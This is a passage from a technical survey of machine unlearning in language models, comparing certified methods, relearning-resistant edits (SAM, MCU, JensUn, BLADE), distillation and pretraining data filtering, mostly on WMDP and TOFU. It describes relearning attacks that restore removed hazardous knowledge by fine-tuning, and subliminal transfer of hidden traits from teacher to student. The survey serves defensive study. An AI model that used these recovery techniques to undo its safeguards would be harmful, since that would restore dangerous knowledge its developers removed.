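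Dolgova and Stich narrow the guarantee to the two starting points that matter, the original model and its retrained counterpart. They estimate the distance between the two by training ten pairs of models with and without some of the data, and use that estimate to set the amount of noise. They add the noise to one block of weights at a time. After deleting one CIFAR-10 class, their classifier scored 83.4 percent on test images and took 0.85 minutes to produce, compared with 86.1 percent and 46 minutes for the retrained one.

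The certificate depends on the estimated distance. If the true distance is larger, the same run has a larger ε, and so a weaker guarantee, than the developer thought. The estimate also requires several complete training runs, and a developer with enough compute to do those for a large language model could retrain it once instead.

Zhang and colleagues use a Newton step to approximate the retrained classifier. Their upper limit on the approximation's error depends on how sharply the loss can curve. Nobody can compute this for a real network, so they chose values for it by hand, which they acknowledge makes the certified level imprecise. On CIFAR-10, the actual error was about 26, while the proven limit ranged from 44 to 35,078, depending on a setting of the method.

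Even the lowest limit would require noise with a standard deviation of about 212 on every weight for ε = 1. Yet the classifier scored 83.0 on test images both before and after unlearning, so Zhang and colleagues must have added far less noise and obtained a far larger ε. After unlearning, it scored 87.8 on the images it was supposed to forget, compared with 88.0 for the original classifier and 82.7 for the retrained one. The scores varied by more than 3 points between runs, but they are no evidence that the classifier forgot anything. How much a "certified" guarantee means depends on the value of ε.

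Even a sound proof assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round at every step. In *From Mathematical to Executable Certificates for Machine Unlearning*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) check the finished weights. They compute a strict limit on how far these weights are from the ones exact retraining would give, including all rounding errors. This matters most after many deletions in a row, when small errors add up and the program's stored figures can look correct even though the model has drifted from the retrained one.

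Quantization cannot weaken an (ε, δ) bound, but it changes the weights and can therefore break a limit on distance, so Zhao and colleagues require a new check after any such conversion. A limit on distance also has to be combined with added noise to limit what a model reveals, because two models can be very close and still differ in what they reveal, as the one-weight model did. In Zhao and colleagues' largest experiments, the certificate covers a linear head on the frozen internal representations of a model with three billion weights. It does not cover anything the frozen part learned from the deleted data.

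*How to sketch a learning algorithm* (Gunn, 2026) describes a method for predicting what the reference would do without training it. During the original training, the method stores extra information about how the result would change if the developer gave some examples less weight. This information can later be used to estimate, for example, the probability that the model would have produced a certain sentence without an artist's work. For an error of at most η, the extra computation during training grows with 1/η², so halving the error takes about four times as much. The proof assumes that small changes in the data have limited effects on the result, and Gunn has checked this only on microgpt, a minimal language model. If the assumption held for large models, testers could estimate a reference's score where retraining is too expensive.

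### Slow relearning is not a certificate

A certificate limits how fast an unlearned model can relearn compared with the reference, but relearning no faster than the reference does not prove that a model meets the certificate's (ε, δ) bound. That bound must hold for every set of weights and therefore for every attack, whereas a relearning test shows only what happened under one attack.

Hsu and colleagues measured how many passes an image classifier needed before its loss on the forgotten images came within 5 percent of the original model's. On CIFAR-10, a reference model retrained without those images needed about 17. Classifiers unlearned with SCRUB and with a method that Hsu and colleagues propose, neither of which has a certificate, had not reached that threshold after 30. Judged by relearning time alone, both would seem to have forgotten more thoroughly than the retrained model. But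 Siddiqui and colleagues found that fine-tuning a SCRUB classifier on the retain set alone restored its knowledge of forgotten images. The two experiments used different forget sets, so they do not contradict each other, but they show how much the conclusion can depend on the attack.

The results of Zhang and colleagues suggest the same. Their certified CIFAR-10 classifier took 25 passes to relearn, while the retrained one took 17. But their classifier still recognized the forgotten images about as well as the original did, so forgetting cannot explain why it relearned more slowly. A classifier unlearned by gradient ascent, with no certificate, took 17 passes, the same as the retrained one. Zhang and colleagues also chose the loss threshold for relearning by hand, because most methods reached the original model's loss within one pass.

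A model can also match the reference model's outputs and still retain the knowledge. Yang and Yeung tested unlearned models that closely matched the reference on the sentences used in training. On paraphrases of the forgotten facts, the loss of these models was on average 2.82 lower than that of a model that had never learned the facts, so they retained much of what they were supposed to have lost. In another test, Yang and Yeung took models that contained the facts and lowered the raw scores of the answers to be forgotten by a fixed amount. In 12 of 45 cases, the altered model passed every check on its outputs, although all of its knowledge was still in the weights.

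## Edits to a trained model that are built to resist recovery

No certificate yet covers all the weights of a large language model, so a developer who wants an edit to last has to choose a method by its test results. Several newer methods keep the usual sum of a forget term and a retain term but change the forget term so that its effect is harder to undo with later training. TAR and RepNoise, two earlier attempts to resist fine-tuning, failed when outside teams searched more widely for attacks. Most of the newer methods have not yet been tested this way.

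### Flattening the forget loss

Each step of relearning should bring back less if unlearning ends where the forgotten fact's gradient is small. Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, look for such places with sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), an existing technique for finding weights around which a loss is flat. They choose the weights θ that minimize

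max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ of ℓ_f(θ + δ) + λ × ℓ_r(θ),

where ℓ_f is a forget loss that falls as the model forgets, such as NPO's, and ℓ_r is the retain loss. The change δ stands for an attacker's edit to the weights, and ρ limits its overall length. The aim is a model whose worst neighbor also lacks the knowledge.

Each unlearning step approximates that neighbor by moving the weights a distance ρ in the direction that raises the forget loss ℓ_f fastest. It then computes the gradient of the forget loss at the neighbor and applies it to the weights from before the move. For small ρ, this is roughly equivalent to minimizing ℓ_f + ρ × ‖gradient of ℓ_f‖, which penalizes steepness.

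Fan and colleagues set ρ, the size of the simulated attack, to 0.01, which is about 0.0000001 per weight when spread over seven billion weights. Reversing an edit like the one Mishra and Mehreen measured, which changed weights by 0.00003 on average, would require moving the weights at least 250 times as far. The protection therefore depends on the flat region extending far beyond the distance the method checks.

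Fan and colleagues tested SAM on Zephyr-7B using WMDP's biosecurity questions. The original model answers about 64 percent of these correctly. They fine-tuned the unlearned models on 20 to 60 texts from the forget set and averaged the results over five random draws. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly, and the last column gives general ability before relearning.

| Method | After unlearning | 20 texts, 1 pass | 20 texts, 3 passes | 60 texts, 1 pass | MMLU |
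|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 26 | 43 | 63 | 63 | 44 |
| NPO with SAM | 26 | 30 | 41 | 55 | 42 |
| Gradient difference | 27 | 55 | 64 | 64 | 43 |
| Gradient difference with SAM | 28 | 35 | 47 | 56 | 46 |
| RMU | 34 | 61 | 64 | 64 | 57 |
| RMU with SAM | 34 | 58 | 59 | 60 | 57 |

SAM helps NPO a lot when the attacker has only 20 texts. With 60 texts, the advantage shrinks to 8 points, and the model regains about 77 percent of the original model's margin above chance. Three passes over 20 texts are the same amount of training as one pass over 60, so the variety of texts matters more here than the number of steps.

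RMU gains little from SAM. Fan and colleagues explain that RMU edits only three layers, while an attacker can change every layer in the model. RMU was the only method here that kept most of the model's general ability. NPO with SAM lowered Zephyr-7B's MMLU score by about 16 points, from about 58 percent.

On MUSE, SAM reduced recovery but did not prevent it. After training on samples of the forgotten Harry Potter text, the NPO model's verbatim score rose from 0 to 67.5, and with SAM it rose to 58.4. On the news articles, the score reached 56.6 without SAM and 51.5 with it, compared with 58.3 for the original model. Raising ρ to 0.1 lowered the Harry Potter score to 53.0 but reduced retained knowledge by a third. MUSE has a retrained reference model, but Fan and colleagues did not give it the same training, so some of these gains may be new learning rather than recovery.

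### Editing the minor components

*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* examines activations instead of the loss, using principal component analysis to find the directions along which they vary most. A few dominant directions account for most of the variation on forget-set text. Unlearning mainly moved the activations along these directions, and relearning often reversed more than 90 percent of that movement. Changes along the minor directions survived relearning better.

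A simplified model of training gives the share of a change that relearning reverses along direction k after T steps:

1 − exp(−c × σₖ² × T),

where σₖ² is the variance along that direction and c is a constant. Suppose one direction has a hundredth of another's variance. By the time relearning has reversed 99 percent of the change along the dominant direction, it has reversed only 4.5 percent along the minor one. By this formula alone, minor-component unlearning (MCU) only delays recovery. The paper adds that gradients along minor directions differ from text to text and tend to cancel out, so even long training on related text may not restore them.

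MCU removes the dominant part of each activation h before computing the forget loss:

P(h) = h − Σ (h · vₖ) vₖ,

where the sum covers the average activation and the most dominant directions, 8 or 32 in all. The strongest version applies this to the MLPs, the blocks in each layer that process tokens one at a time. With h₀ as the original output of such a block, the loss is

max(0, P(h) · P(h₀) / ‖P(h₀)‖²),

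which falls from 1 to 0 as the remaining part of the output becomes perpendicular to the original.

For example, suppose the output has two coordinates and h₀ is (10, 1), so the first coordinate dominates. Without the projection, changing the output to (−0.1, 1) is enough to bring the loss to zero, and the second coordinate stays the same. With the projection, the loss depends only on the second coordinate, so unlearning has to change it.

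The paper tested MCU by retraining the model on four-fifths of the forgotten facts for 100 passes, then measuring the average probability it gave to the correct option on questions about the rest. On WMDP's cybersecurity questions, the original Llama-3.1-8B scored 57.6 percent. After unlearning with the MLP loss alone, retraining brought the score back to 55.8. Adding only MCU lowered this to 52.0, adding only CIR lowered it to 37.2, and adding both lowered it to 31.6. Most of the resistance therefore came from CIR, which filters the weight updates. The choice of directions also matters, since removing the same number of random directions instead of the dominant ones gave 37.6, no better than CIR alone.

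These models had forgotten to different degrees before retraining, so the paper also compared copies with matching scores.

| Questions | Method | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | CIR | 23.6 | 38.9 |
| Cybersecurity | CIR and MCU | 23.9 | 32.6 |
| Biosecurity | CIR | 23.2 | 29.6 |
| Biosecurity | CIR and MCU | 22.8 | 25.4 |

MCU still has the advantage, although it needed more unlearning steps to reach the same starting score. The held-out fifths contain only about 41 and 29 questions, so the differences are only one to three questions. MCU also reduced recovery on the two other models tested, so the direction of the difference is more certain than its size.

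In another attack, the attacker has the original model and trains the unlearned one to reproduce the original's activations. The paper describes this as a stronger threat, but it brought the score on the cybersecurity questions only to 28.7, less than ordinary retraining did, so withstanding it adds little to the evidence.

### A gentler loss and longer training

Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning That Lasts*, propose JensUn, which trains a model to reply "No idea" to questions about forgotten facts. A model can satisfy that objective by suppression alone, which makes JensUn's results under relearning surprising. JensUn differs from ordinary refusal training in its loss, the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

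JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M), with M = ½(P + Q).

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. P is the model's distribution over the next token. Q puts all its probability on the refusal's next token on the forget set, and is the original model's distribution on the retain set.

JSD cannot exceed log 2, about 0.69, and its pull on the model is weak at first. If the refusal token has probability q, the slopes of the loss with respect to the logits have a total size of 2(1 − q) for KL and

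q(1 − q) × log((1 + q)/q)

for JSD. With q at 0.001, these are 2.0 and 0.007. The retain term also has no slope at the start, because the model still matches the original. A strong forget term therefore does damage before the retain term can respond, while JSD lets the two grow together. Singh and colleagues argue that this permits long unlearning runs without ruining the model.

JensUn was tested on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with 100 questions about five little-known historical topics, such as the Cod Wars and the Salem witch trials. The model had learned these facts in pretraining. A fact counts as remembered if the model correctly answers any of 15 paraphrases of the question, with or without other questions and their answers placed before it. Before unlearning, 76 percent of the facts counted as remembered.

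The two relearning runs each lasted 600 steps, with 16 examples per step. One used 200 general-knowledge questions and the other used the 400 questions in the retain set. The table shows the percentage of forgotten facts that each model produced.

| Method | Unlearning steps | After unlearning | After general knowledge | After retain set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 400 | 1 | 48 | 53 |
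| KL to the same refusal | 400 | 2 | 43 | 51 |
| RMU | 400 | 11 | 14 | 23 |
| JensUn | 200 | 0 | 3 | 23 |
| JensUn | 400 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

The extra 200 unlearning steps had no visible effect on the JensUn model's answers before it was trained on the retain set, but they prevented most of the recovery during that training. Doubling the steps did not help the other methods.

RMU's result suggests that this attack may be weak. RMU models regained nearly all of their lost multiple-choice accuracy in other tests, but stayed at or below 24 percent in this one. Singh and colleagues graded only written answers, and Hu and colleagues found that relearning restored an RMU model's multiple-choice score far more than its written answers. A relearned JensUn model could likewise output "No idea" and still give the right answer a higher probability than the wrong ones.

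Training on some of the forgotten facts is a more demanding test. When Singh and colleagues retrained on two of the five topics, the model answered 3 of the 60 questions on the other topics after 200 steps, 8 after 600 and 9 after 1,000. If the original model's 76 percent accuracy also applies to those topics, about a fifth of the knowledge had returned. In a separate test, retraining on 2, 5 or 10 of the 20 Salem questions recovered 0 of 18, 1 of 15 and 1 of 10 held-out answers, respectively. These groups are too small to rule out substantial recovery. A model that had regained 39 percent of its facts would have a 5 percent chance of answering at most 1 of 10 questions.

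The 400-step JensUn model also gave none of the forgotten answers when quantized to 8 or 4 bits. The 200-step model's accuracy on retained topics fell from 60.1 to 56.0 percent, and its MMLU score fell from 59.6 to 57.7. Forgetting was less complete on RWKU, where a Phi-3 model trained to forget 20 famous people still answered 17 to 20 percent of the questions about them. Singh and colleagues report no relearning test for that model.

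### Strong forgetting scores that do not last

Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee (2026), in *BLADE*, describe a method that scores very well until someone fine-tunes the model. For each token of a forgotten text, its forget loss is

max(0, τ × log V − H(p)),

where H(p) is the uncertainty of the model's prediction, V is the number of possible tokens and τ is 0.7. Once the uncertainty reaches 70 percent of its maximum, the gradient is exactly zero. BLADE trains on retained data before each forgetting step. It also penalizes any retain loss above a set limit, with a penalty that rises quickly after a violation and falls slowly.

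On TOFU with 20 forgotten authors, a one-billion-weight Llama model edited with BLADE gave the forgotten answers an average probability of 0.9 percent, compared with 11.6 percent for a reference model retrained without those authors. The edited model's utility was 0.593, almost the same as the reference's 0.591. Jailbreak prompts succeeded less than 3 percent of the time. A composite of utility and forgetting was 0.80 for BLADE and 0.68 for the reference. The reference scored lower because the composite increases when the forgotten answers become less probable than they are for a model that never saw the authors.

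Toufikuzzaman and colleagues then fine-tuned the unlearned models for one pass over the forget set. Across two model sizes and three forget sets, BLADE's composite score fell by 69 percent on average, to roughly 0.25. On the smaller model, an NPO variant that had forgotten very little scored about the same without relearning. The score of PDU, an earlier method that also limits the retain loss, fell by 61 percent.

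This training data contained every answer, and the reference model did not get the same training. But in Chen and colleagues' experiments on TOFU, one pass over the forget set hardly improved the reference model's recall. Much of BLADE's drop therefore probably came from knowledge that was still in the weights, though the two experiments used different settings and measures.

Toufikuzzaman and colleagues suspect that BLADE stops unlearning as soon as the forgotten text is hidden. This is plausible because the gradient of BLADE's forget loss falls to zero at about that point, whereas JensUn became more resistant to recovery when unlearning continued after the answers had disappeared.

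BLADE also stores its edit in adapters, the weights that LoRA adds. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues see an advantage in this, because switching the adapters off restores the original model. Anyone who receives the adapters as a separate file can also switch them off. To prevent this, a developer would have to merge them into the main weights before publishing the model.

### The methods side by side

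All the controls in the table contained the forgotten facts, unlike the retrained reference in the test of Forget–Retain Pruning. The figures in brackets are scores after relearning. Each paper uses its own measure, so scores are comparable only within a row.

| Method and test bed | Budget it withstood | Where knowledge returned | Control with the same training | Utility lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
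| NPO with SAM, WMDP biosecurity | 20 texts, one pass (30%, from 26%) | 60 texts, one pass (55%) | NPO without SAM | About 16 points on MMLU |
| MLP loss with CIR and MCU, WMDP cybersecurity | Four-fifths of the facts, 100 passes (31.6%, from 25.9%) | No larger test | The same loss without MCU | 0.4 points on MMLU |
| JensUn, historical facts | 600 steps on the retain set (3%, from 1%) | Two of five topics, 1,000 steps (15% of the rest) | Other unlearned models; none for the test by topic | 1.9 points on MMLU, 4.1 on retained topics (200-step model) |
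| BLADE, TOFU | None | Forget set, one pass (composite down 69%) | PDU | None compared with the reference |

### Where the tests disagree

Two later papers contradict the claim that SAM makes NPO resistant to relearning. In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, relearning raised the score of NPO with SAM on the cybersecurity questions from 27.7 to 57.7 percent, the same as the original model's score. NPO without SAM reached 57.1 percent. Singh and colleagues found that relearning raised the score of NPO with SAM on their historical facts from 15 to 58 percent.

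The first result is the stronger evidence, but it comes from a much larger attack than any Fan and colleagues tried. SAM's advantage was already shrinking between 20 and 60 texts, so it could well disappear after 100 passes over most of the forgotten facts. The two sets of results are compatible if SAM only slows relearning. Singh and colleagues say they could not make the method work on their facts despite a small search of settings. Their version was also badly damaged before relearning. Its replies scored 0.1 for quality, where 0.5 means as good as the original. Its recovery is therefore weak evidence about how a well-tuned version would behave.

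SAM does better in combination with CIR. On the cybersecurity questions, the model edited using the MLP loss with CIR and SAM recovered to only 28.5 percent, compared with 31.6 for CIR and MCU, from almost the same starting score. MCU did better on the biosecurity questions and the dates in Years, by 5 and 6 points respectively. The paper concludes that working on activations is more effective than flattening the loss, but its results only partly support this.

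JensUn and MCU have the best results here, but neither paper tests the other's method. The MCU paper did not test quantization, and JensUn's main relearning runs used a single learning rate. The evidence for each method comes from the team that proposed it, on models with at most nine billion weights. A fairer comparison would apply both methods to the same independent dates, vary the learning rate and text format, and try both LoRA and full fine-tuning. It would score the probabilities of the answer options as well as written answers.

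## Rebuilding the model: distillation and filtered training data

The methods in the previous section all edit the original weights, so some of what those weights held may survive. A developer can avoid this by building new weights that never held the knowledge. Retraining from scratch without the forget set does this, but it takes a full training run and requires finding all the text to leave out. Researchers have tried to ease both requirements by training a new model on an unlearned model's outputs, or by controlling which weights learn what during pretraining.

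### Same outputs, different weights

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, tested whether the starting weights matter when the outputs are the same. They trained a model with 100 million weights on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and a reference model of the same design on the English alone. They then trained two more models to imitate the reference model's outputs on text in both languages. One started from the bilingual model's weights and the other from random weights.

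Both students matched the reference almost perfectly. But when Lee and colleagues fine-tuned them on Korean, the student that started from the bilingual weights learned it much faster than the reference did, while the student that started from random weights learned it about as slowly as the reference. They found the same result with a 300-million-weight model meant to lose multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction.

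The students had the same teacher and the same training text, so the difference must come from their starting weights.

### Distilling an unlearned teacher

Outside such experiments, a developer has no reference model to imitate. Lee and colleagues therefore used an unlearned model as the teacher, in two steps:

1. Apply an ordinary unlearning method to the original model, using small samples of what it should forget and keep.
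2. Train a model with random weights to imitate the unlearned model's outputs on the original pretraining text, which nobody has to sort.

At each position in the text, the loss in the second step is

KL(teacher ‖ student) = Σ p_T(v) × log[p_T(v) / p_S(v)],

where p_T and p_S are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to token v, and the sum covers all possible tokens. The first step needs labels for less than 0.01 percent of the pretraining data, whereas filtering requires a decision about every document.

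Lee and colleagues made teachers with gradient difference, RMU and MaxEnt, which pushes predictions on forget-set text towards equal probability for every token. They then fine-tuned the teachers, the students and the reference on the forgotten material for 500 steps at ten learning rates, and plotted the worst case across learning rates at each point. The reference's curve is the baseline because the fine-tuning itself teaches the forgotten skill.

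With all three methods, the students relearned both Korean and arithmetic more slowly than their teachers, and some of their curves came close to the reference's. RMU did worst on arithmetic. Its teacher solved 62 percent of the problems it was meant to keep and 6.8 percent of those it was meant to forget, compared with 80 and 1.3 percent for the MaxEnt teacher. *DUET* (2026) also found that students do poorly when their teacher is poor. Distilling a model unlearned by gradient ascent gave weak forgetting and damaged general knowledge.

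### Why outputs can leave knowledge behind

The student learns only from the teacher's probabilities on the distillation text. The teacher needs grammar and general knowledge to predict English well, so its probabilities reflect both. On Korean text, a MaxEnt teacher gives almost every token the same probability, so a student that imitates it doesn't learn which Korean word should come next. If neither the text nor the teacher's outputs depend on a forgotten answer, the student's weights cannot contain information about it.

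This condition fails if the teacher only partly hides an answer. The suppressed model in the first section still gave "1948" forty times the probability of "1949". If the distillation text includes the question of when the WHO was founded, a student that imitates this model will learn the same ratio, and the date will be in the new weights too. A developer could also accidentally reteach the knowledge by adding the ordinary training loss on unfiltered text to the imitation loss.

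A teacher model's outputs can also pass on traits that are not visible in them. In subliminal learning, a teacher that prefers a certain animal writes lists of numbers, and a student trained on those lists comes to prefer the same animal. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that the effect occurs mainly when the teacher and student start from the same weights.

*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) found that subliminal learning can also happen between models with different starting weights, though much more weakly. When teacher and student were the same small model, 97 percent of students named the animal with a higher probability than any control student did, and their probability typically rose by 35 percentage points. When the starting weights and the order of the training data both differed, 19 percent of students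 exceeded every control, with a typical increase of 0.8 points.

Random starting weights therefore reduce hidden transfer but do not rule it out. These teachers openly expressed their preference when asked, so the experiments do not show whether a fact the teacher withholds could pass to a student in the same way. Where Lee and colleagues' students relearned almost as slowly as the reference, little can have passed to them.

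### Damaging the weights instead of replacing them

Distilling into random weights takes about as many training steps as pretraining did. To save some of them, Lee and colleagues developed UNDO (Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs), which starts the student from a damaged copy of the unlearned model:

starting weights = (1 − α) × unlearned weights + α × β × random weights.

The student is an undamaged copy of the teacher when α is 0 and completely random when α and β are both 1. When α is 0.6 and β is 0.1, a weight of 0.02 shrinks to 0.008 and receives noise at 6 percent of the usual size for random starting weights. Distillation then repairs the student until it reaches at least 95 percent of the teacher's performance on the retained material or has gone through the pretraining data once.

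More damage made relearning slower but took longer to repair. At the strongest setting, UNDO resisted relearning as well as the reference model did and used 60 to 80 percent of the training steps needed to retrain from scratch. The saving in computation is probably smaller, because each distillation step takes more computation than an ordinary training step. An ordinary step spends about a third of its computation on the model's outputs and the rest on the gradients. Distillation also computes the teacher's outputs, which adds another third if the teacher is the same size. By this estimate, UNDO would need 80 to 107 percent of the computation for retraining.

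UNDO did less well on WMDP, where Lee and colleagues applied it to Gemma-2-2B, an open model with about two billion weights. They had the resources to distill on only 300 million tokens, or 0.015 percent of the amount used in pretraining, which was too little to repair heavy damage. The original model scored 55 percent on MMLU. After distillation, it scored 49 percent with α at 0.25 and 25 percent, the score expected from guessing, with α at 0.6.

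Lee and colleagues therefore used 0.25. UNDO still slowed relearning, but other methods balanced resistance and general ability about as well. They expect a developer with more computing power and the original pretraining data to do better, but the strong results so far come from models with at most 300 million weights. In the WMDP test they also set β to 0, so they damaged the model only by shrinking its weights. Shrinking alone removes no information, as we saw with the one-weight model, so any removal had to come from the distillation.

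### Leaving the text out of pretraining

*Deep Ignorance* tested filtering on a larger scale, with models of 6.9 billion weights trained on 550 billion tokens. To build the filter, the researchers had a language model extract key terms from 24,453 papers on hazardous biology. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, more than 90 percent of the total, were kept. A small classifier could then check the rest and return the harmless ones to the training data. Filtering took less than 1 percent of the computation used for training.

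For the stricter of two filtered models, the researchers removed every document with two or more of the terms, about 8 percent of the pretraining documents, without using the classifier. For the other model, they ran the classifier on the flagged documents in the last 50 billion tokens, which reduced the share removed there from 9.4 to 5.0 percent. They replaced the removed documents with others, so all the models trained on the same amount of text. They saw no loss of ability outside biology.

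They also changed the test, because always choosing the longest option answers 46 percent of WMDP's biosecurity questions correctly. They removed every question that three other models could answer from the options alone. In a second version, they hid the list of options and measured the probability the model assigned to each answer separately. The models trained on filtered data scored about as well as guessing on this version.

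The filtered models resisted the 10,000 steps of fine-tuning mentioned earlier, which made two passes over the hazardous papers and took 17 hours on two graphics processors. The researchers ran this attack four times, twice with LoRA and twice on all the weights. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models protected by circuit breaking, a method applied after pretraining that scrambles the activations on hazardous text. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly restored the circuit-breaking models' knowledge but left the filtered models' scores unchanged. All four attacks used the same learning rate, so trying others might have recovered more.

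Filtering did not stop the models from using information in the prompt. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of hazardous papers, and the filtered models answered these questions well when the prompt included the abstract. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model largely prevented this, but no combination of defenses withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract.

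### How much teaching it takes

A model trained without text on a subject can still learn it later, but estimates of how much text this takes vary widely. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, trained models on Wikipedia without its biology articles. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, trained models on educational web pages without the medical ones. Both teams then fine-tuned their models on the missing subject until the loss matched that of a model trained on unfiltered data. The table shows how many million tokens of text on the subject this took.

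| Source and subject | Model size | Unlearned with RMU | Filtered | Proposed method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shilov and colleagues, biology | 254 million | 13 | 85 to 92 | 92 |
| Glarou and Jaggi, medicine | 1 billion | 0.15 | 0.10 | 2.09 |

The filtered models' resistance, measured in training tokens, differs by a factor of almost a thousand, probably because the targets differ. The unfiltered Wikipedia model had seen about 137 million tokens of biology articles similar to those in the test, so a filtered model had a lot to learn before it could match it. Glarou and Jaggi measured the loss on medical research papers, but their unfiltered model had learned medicine from web pages. A filtered model may come close to the unfiltered model's loss by picking up the style and vocabulary of such papers, before it has learned much medicine. A filter's resistance in tokens therefore means little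 unless the target and the test are also given.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual medical words and phrases from the training text and kept the rest of each document. A model trained on unfiltered text needed only 1/7,000 of the computation to reach the same loss on medical text as a token-filtered model with 1.8 billion weights, compared with about 1/30 for document filtering. Undoing the document filter took 1.5 times as much fine-tuning text as undoing RMU, and undoing the token filter took 13 times as much.

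DETER, the method of Glarou and Jaggi, uses some of the removed documents during pretraining. After every 50 ordinary training steps, it takes one step of gradient ascent on medical text. A billion-weight model trained this way was about 20 times as slow to learn from medical papers as one trained with filtering alone, with almost no increase in its loss on general text. The improvement was only threefold in a model with 113 million weights.

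A filtered model was not trained on medical documents, apart from those the filter missed. With DETER, the weights depend on medical documents, so they could contain information that filtering would have kept out. Two million tokens is also a small amount for an attacker who has the text.

### What the filter misses

Filtering works only if it finds nearly all the relevant text. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early language model trained on English documents, picked up some French from short quotations in them. When they added random errors to their filter's labels, even a small increase in the error rate made filtering much less effective. They also warn that larger models may learn dangerous skills from the few examples that get through.

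A stricter filter catches more hazardous text but also removes more harmless text. According to Shilov and colleagues, the *Deep Ignorance* classifier can catch 98 percent of hazardous documents, but then only 44 percent of the documents it flags are hazardous. Rathi and Radford found that strict filtering can work even with a poor classifier, because a large enough model learns the subjects meant to be kept from the remaining text. But their strictest filters lowered performance on every subject.

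### Confining knowledge to removable weights

Another approach keeps the hazardous text but controls which weights learn from it. *Gradient Routing* (2024) introduced the idea of blocking gradients selectively, so that chosen data trains only a chosen part of the network. Shilov and colleagues developed it into selective gradient masking (SGTM). For the Wikipedia model, they reserved a small part of each layer for biology, including 64 of its 4,096 neurons, and treated each article according to its label:

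- Articles labeled as biology change only the reserved weights.
- For articles known to be about other subjects, the reserved weights are set to zero, so the model learns to work without them.
- Unlabeled articles train all the weights in the ordinary way.

After training, the developer permanently sets the reserved weights to zero. The resulting model relearned biology as slowly as the strictly filtered one (see the table above). Reaching the same general performance took about 5 percent more computation than with ordinary training.

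Unlike filtering, SGTM tolerates missing labels. Once the reserved weights specialize in a subject, unlabeled text on that subject also mostly changes those weights. Shilov and colleagues tested this by trying to remove Spanish from a model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabeled. After they deleted the reserved weights, the model knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of it, less than 1 percent of the unlabeled amount.

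*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to several subjects at once. Its method, GRAM, adds a small module for each of virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. A single training run yields versions of the model with any combination of these subjects. In models with 50 million to 5 billion weights, deleting a module had nearly the same effect as filtering its subject out of the training data.

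When half the training data had no labels, GRAM did better than filtering. After deletion, the GRAM model's loss on the removed subjects matched that of an ordinary model 60 percent of the way through training, compared with 85 percent for filtering.

Deleting a module does not guarantee that the knowledge is gone. In the experiments on these four subjects, about half the batches of specialized text also changed the shared weights, which remain after the module is deleted. The relearning test used only about 500,000 tokens, and Roland and colleagues acknowledge that training on more would probably restore some of the knowledge. They also do not know whether the separation survives the further training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. *Pristine Models* (2026) tried a similar strategy on image generators and found that it isolated unwanted knowledge less well than a method that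 controls the separation explicitly.

These methods must be in place before pretraining starts. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) adapts the idea to finished models with 26 to 35 billion weights. The models are mixtures of experts, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small subnetworks (the experts). The method, REX, copies the experts that the router selects most for hazardous text, relative to general text, and weakens the originals. Further training updates only the copies on hazardous text and only the original experts on general text. The developer then deletes the copies. Some of the knowledge stays in the original experts and in weights that REX never trains, so the developer also applies a light version of RMU to the remaining model.

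On Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, REX lowered accuracy on WMDP's biosecurity questions from 83.2 to 32.4 percent. Ordinary fine-tuning on 250 million tokens then raised it to 42.8 percent, compared with a rise from 44.1 to 78.3 percent for a model unlearned with RMU. But in Jin and colleagues' procedure, the developer reattaches the copied experts during this fine-tuning and deletes them again before release, so some of the returning knowledge can collect in experts that the public never receives. Someone who fine-tunes the public version doesn't have those experts to delete, so the result is much better evidence about the developer's own updates than about attacks on published weights.

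### What rebuilding costs

Filtering adds little to the cost of training a new model, because the developer has to pay for pretraining anyway, but filtering an existing model's data means paying for pretraining again. A developer who wants to offer five versions of a model with different knowledge needs five training runs with filtering, but only one with GRAM.

Distillation makes most sense for a developer who already planned to distill the model. Companies often train a smaller model to imitate a large one because the smaller one is cheaper to run. Lee and colleagues point out that unlearning the large model first would then add little to the cost. They tested the method only with student models of the same design as their teachers, so nobody yet knows whether a smaller student would resist relearning equally well.

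None of these methods suits repeated requests to erase individual facts. Each request would require another round of distillation or pretraining, unless the developer had already confined that fact to weights that could be deleted.
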